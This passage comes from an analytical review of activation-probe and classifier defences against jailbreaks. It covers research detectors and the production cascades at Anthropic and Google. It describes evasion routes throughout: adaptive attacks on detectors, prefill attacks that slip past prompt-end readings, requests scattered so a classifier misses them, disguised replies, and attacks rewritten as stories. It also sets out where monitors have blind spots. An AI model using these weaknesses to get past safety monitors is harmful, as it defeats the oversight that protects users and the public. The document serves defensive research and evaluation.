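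The nearest harmless reference prompt has rank 1 if no harmful prompt is closer to the input, and rank 6 if five are. An ordinary question might have ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1 at four successive layers, while a jailbreak might have 3, 40, 25 and 2, because it resembles harmful requests in the middle of the model and harmless ones near the end. In practice, the detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts to reduce the influence of any single one. A standard outlier-detection algorithm, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags unusual sequences of ranks. The rise and fall in the jailbreak's ranks is roughly what one would expect if the model detected harm but later layers failed to act on it.

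Across ten attacks on four models, the average AUROC was 0.94. In one comparison, MTK caught 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. The 2% figure is probably too low, because the harmless reference set included 200 alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts.

For their adaptive tests, the researchers designed three attacks on MTK and tried each at nine settings on Llama-2-7B. The attack they consider strongest got past the model's refusals in 72% of cases, and the detector caught 76% of the attack prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the corresponding figures were 88% and 85%. The researchers summarise each result as a joint success rate:

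joint success = P(model complies) × (1 − P(detector catches the prompt)).

The rate was 0.17 for Llama-2 and 0.13 for Vicuna, and the worst result at any setting was 0.19. HiddenDetect's corresponding rate was 0.78 on Llama-2 and 0.90 on Vicuna.

Multiplying the compliance rate by the evasion rate gives the joint rate only if compliance and evasion are independent. They may not be, since a prompt that looks more harmless to the detector might also look more harmless to the model. At one setting, 38% of attempts made the model comply and 48% escaped detection. Multiplying these gives a joint rate of 18%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 38%. Counting the prompts that did both, as Derya and Sunar did, would have avoided the problem.

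The researchers attribute MTK's resistance partly to its use of ranks, which an attacker cannot optimise directly and has to approximate. This makes evading prompts harder to find, but not necessarily rare. An attacker with a better approximation, or a method that doesn't need one, might do considerably better.

### Combining several layers in one classifier

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Liu, He and colleagues describe a detector called Sentinel. They first trained a small probe on every layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Different ways of disguising a harmful request defeated the probes at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, text placed before the request mostly defeated probes at the deeper layers, while text placed after it mostly defeated those at the middle layers.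 Sentinel therefore combines layers that tend to fail on different disguises, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in that model.

Sentinel classifies harm rather than detecting conflict, and its training data were narrow. It was trained on 1,000 harmful prompts from a collection derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless, generated descriptions of scenes at home. Its accuracy on a benchmark of jailbreak prompts was still 0.91, compared with 0.72 for JBShield and 0.67 for HiddenDetect. On a broader set of labelled texts, its accuracy was about 0.84 for all the models tested, but its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. This can happen when most of the examples belong to one class, so the 0.84 probably overstates how well Sentinel distinguishes harmful from harmless text.

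The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy of over 94% under adversarial attacks, and its list of contributions extends this to attackers who know the detector. But in the section on adaptive attacks, an informed attack on a single-layer version of Sentinel always succeeded, after an average of 13 steps. Against the full version, the success rate rose from 17% to as much as 58% before the search stalled. Using several layers clearly helped, but a success rate of up to 58% is hard to reconcile with 94% accuracy. The 94% figure may come from prompts that were disguised without Sentinel in mind.

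Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to conflicts between layers, because changes that lowered the harm score at early layers often raised it at deeper ones. This resembles the argument for RTV, and the results again suggest that the defense makes attacks harder. A stricter attack failed completely, but it also required the attacker to keep the model's activations close to those of a refusal. A real attacker has no reason to accept this condition, so the failure is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that informed attacks on Sentinel are effectively infeasible.

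The rates for Sentinel, MTK and RTV are not directly comparable because they come from different models and attacks. The 58% also appears to count prompts that escaped the detector, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer. Another weakness is that all three rates come from the detectors' own developers, and JBShield's developers had reported 0% before outsiders tested it.

### Why these detectors may miss a prefill

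All five detectors take their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. So does the defence in *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026), which averages the readings of 16 attention heads into a risk score and pushes the model towards refusing in proportion to that score. *AISA* found that the heads' readings for a malicious prompt tend to agree at the last formatting token before the reply, which makes it a convenient place to measure. A prefill comes after that token, so it leaves the score unchanged, as it did with Kwon's probe.

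HiddenDetect, Sentinel and AISA should flag an openly harmful request whatever follows it, so they could stop the attack without detecting the prefill. JBShield and RTV are designed to treat the same request as normal and let it through, on the assumption that the model will refuse it, but a prefill prevents that refusal. These two detectors are the best at distinguishing disguised requests from plain ones, which also makes them the most exposed to a prefill attack, since it works with a plain request. If the request is harmless and the model is merely forced to praise blockbuster games, there is nothing for any of the five to detect.

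An operator could instead take the reading at the last token before the model starts generating, which would be inside the inserted text. The published thresholds don't apply there, because the researchers set them on prompts that ended with the user's turn. In the *J-Anchor* experiments, the refusal signal faded more completely than the harm signal during a prefill, so a detector based on refusal might register nothing unusual at that token.

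*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) makes a more general argument about any defence that decides whether to act by checking how closely an activation at one layer matches a benign reference. Such a defence cannot respond to an attack whose activations fall within that reference, even if it repeats the check at every token. Mitra concludes that a monitor should look for signs of compliance in the first few tokens the model generates after the prefill.

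The paper appeared in June 2026 with experiments that seemed to support both the diagnosis and the proposed monitor. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported, including the finding that existing defences miss prefills and all the results for the new monitor. The theoretical argument does not depend on those experiments, but it is nearly true by definition, since a check for benign activations will pass anything whose activations it classifies as benign. Researchers would have to measure whether prefills actually produce such activations.

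Monitoring the reply, as Mitra recommends, would also give a detector more chances to be wrong, because it may make hundreds of decisions per reply instead of one per request. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to shape the text it monitors.

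## Activation probes in production systems

Anthropic and Google both use activation probes to screen conversations with their commercial models. Anthropic's probe also monitors the reply as the model writes it, and a false alarm at that stage interrupts an ordinary customer.

### Why Anthropic added a probe

The original Constitutional Classifiers used one language model to check the request and another to check the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around them. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless text so that the first classifier didn't recognise it. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request, which the second classifier never saw.

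The researchers replaced both with a single classifier that reads the request and the reply together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. A probe needs far less compute because it reads activations the protected model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

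### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

At each token, the probe joins the activations from all the layers into one long vector ψ and computes

z = w·ψ + b.

A high score means the exchange looks harmful so far. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 gave each exchange in the training data one label for the whole text. This is a problem because a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

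Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4. Second, they gave the loss at each position t a weight that depends on the averaged score z̄ there:

weight(t) = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ was 1.

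In an invented exchange with three averaged scores, −3, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 for a plain average over the positions, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74, because the one false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a monitor that stops the reply at the first alarm.

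When the probe runs on live text, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window:

sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁.

The software then has to store only the latest value of s, instead of the last 16 scores.

### The test on red-team exchanges

The researchers tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people hired or rewarded to attack a system) sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

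With the probe in place, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the averaging or the weighting. The best probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The 1.4% figure may understate the true rate, because an attack counted as stopped even if the probe raised the alarm late in the reply.

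Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the exchanges from least to most harmful. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so the probe tends to make different mistakes. This is plausible even though all three learned from similar data, because both external classifiers are language models that read the text from scratch, while the probe is a simple readout from a different and larger model. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the test exchanges, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

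### Rare attacks and the second stage

Detectors that make independent mistakes are valuable because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every million requests are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. In a million requests, it will catch 9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An operator who blocked every flagged request would block more than 100 legitimate requests for each attack stopped.

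A cascade sends the flagged requests to a slower and more accurate classifier. If this second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, roughly 9 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. In general, the share of final alarms that are real is

πdk / [πdk + (1 − π)fm],

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the first stage's detection rate and f its false positive rate. The second stage keeps a share k of the true alarms and m of the false ones. Here the result is about 46%, up from less than 1% after the first stage, and the expensive classifier has run on only about a thousand requests.

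The example is optimistic in assuming that the second stage clears 99% of the false alarms. These are the harmless requests that the first stage scored as most similar to attacks, so a second stage that relied on the same cues would clear fewer of them. If it cleared only 80%, about 200 false alarms would remain. The second stage also can't catch an attack that the first one missed, so developers set the first threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations.

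Anthropic's final system works this way. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened all traffic and escalated about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The decision then used both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. Out of every million queries, it would have escalated about 55,000 and refused about 500 (0.05%). Nobody knows how many of those 500 would be attacks, but at the attack rate in the example, at most 10 could be.

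The table compares the study's four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
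| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computation. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

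The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. But if the final system had been only as strong as the first, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions since testing the first two systems, which makes the results harder to compare.

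The red-teamers worked through an API, so unlike the strongest attackers of research detectors, they could not use the probe's weights or the model's activations. Such a programme can miss attacks. No participant in the earlier cascade's programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

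### What the labels teach the probe

Anthropic's labels record whether an exchange contains harmful content that the model should have refused, not whether anything forced the model to write it. Anthropic's probe, like Kwon's, therefore learns to detect harm. Its success shows that activations are useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence that conflict signals are.

The probe might still have learned to use a conflict signal by accident. It reads every layer, so it could use a gap between the model's representations of harm and refusal if that helped to predict the labels. Its unusual mistakes fit this explanation, but they could equally arise because it is a different kind of classifier. Researchers could investigate by removing the refusal direction from the activations and checking whether the probe's accuracy falls. They could also run the probe on harmless replies with and without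 a forced opening.

Because the probe scores the reply as well as the request, it should still help to stop the harmful text that follows a prefill.

### Long prompts and other surprises for Gemini's probes

Production traffic also contains inputs unlike the probe's training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes process only the user's input, so a prefill would not change their scores.

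Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, and it missed 99% of the long attacks. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is still about −1.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average finds the harmful passage but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest score wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

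The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ,

where vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is a learned measure of its importance. The highest window average is the probe's final score. A short harmful passage can stand out in its own window, but a single odd token has less influence.

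The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap in error between an ordinary attention probe, which weights tokens by learned importance across the whole prompt, and the best performance possible. These are some of the results:

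| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
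| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed and AlphaEvolve designs performed nearly as well after training only on short prompts, but they helped less with other kinds of unfamiliar input. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns and more than two-fifths of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

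These results raise a question about how well Anthropic's probe works on longer conversations, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their 7,000-exchange test to 20,000 tokens. The Google study's linear probe with a moving average, which smooths scores in a similar way to Anthropic's, wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. But the Google probe read a single layer and had none of Anthropic's changes to the training loss, so Anthropic's probe may do much better.

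False alarms are a particular problem in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security. Google's cascade therefore uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the overall error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

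Google has since deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings directly informed this deployment, and they describe probes that read the model's output as an important next step.

### Anthropic's cyber safeguards in 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic was using the same two-stage design against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5. A probe screened all traffic, and a trained language model then assessed the flagged traffic, taking the probe's score into account. According to Anthropic's system card, the training data included jailbreaks from automated attackers and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which can enable large-scale abuse. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the first stage as flagging "cyber related" traffic. Classifying traffic by subject is further from detecting internal conflict than classifying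 it by harm.

Policy also sets the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Opus 5's safeguards let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's had blocked, but they still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code, so searching it mostly helps defenders. This distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone has pushed the model into answering.

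Outside testers had little success against Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work readily on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none in 150 attempts per task. These tests covered the whole system, so they don't measure how much the probe contributed.

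Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber skills, and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, so after a false alarm the user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

Developers can also adjust such safeguards without retraining the model they protect. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases in July. In August, Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The July classifier might not stop new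 techniques, which is why Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### Who can run a probe, and for how long it works

A company that builds a product on someone else's API can screen the text with a separate classifier, but it usually can't add its own probe because providers rarely share activations. The provider can add a probe but has to connect it correctly to every service that offers the model. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in this infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

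A probe's weights also fit only one model. A new model represents the same text with different activations, so Anthropic needed one probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and another for Sonnet 4.5. The developer can keep the labelled conversations, run them through the new model and fit the probe again. This takes little compute for short texts, but the developer also has to redo the thresholds and the red-teaming. A probe's performance also depends partly on its random starting point, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data.

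Another Anthropic method avoids the refitting by having the model assess the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

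A 1% false-positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, too many for automatic blocking but manageable if people review only the most urgent cases. Self-assessment resembles the follow-up question about whether a model meant its reply, except that the model is asked about harm instead of intention. It could therefore work even with models that can't detect whether someone else wrote part of their reply.

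None of these monitors restrains someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, because that person can simply leave the monitor out.
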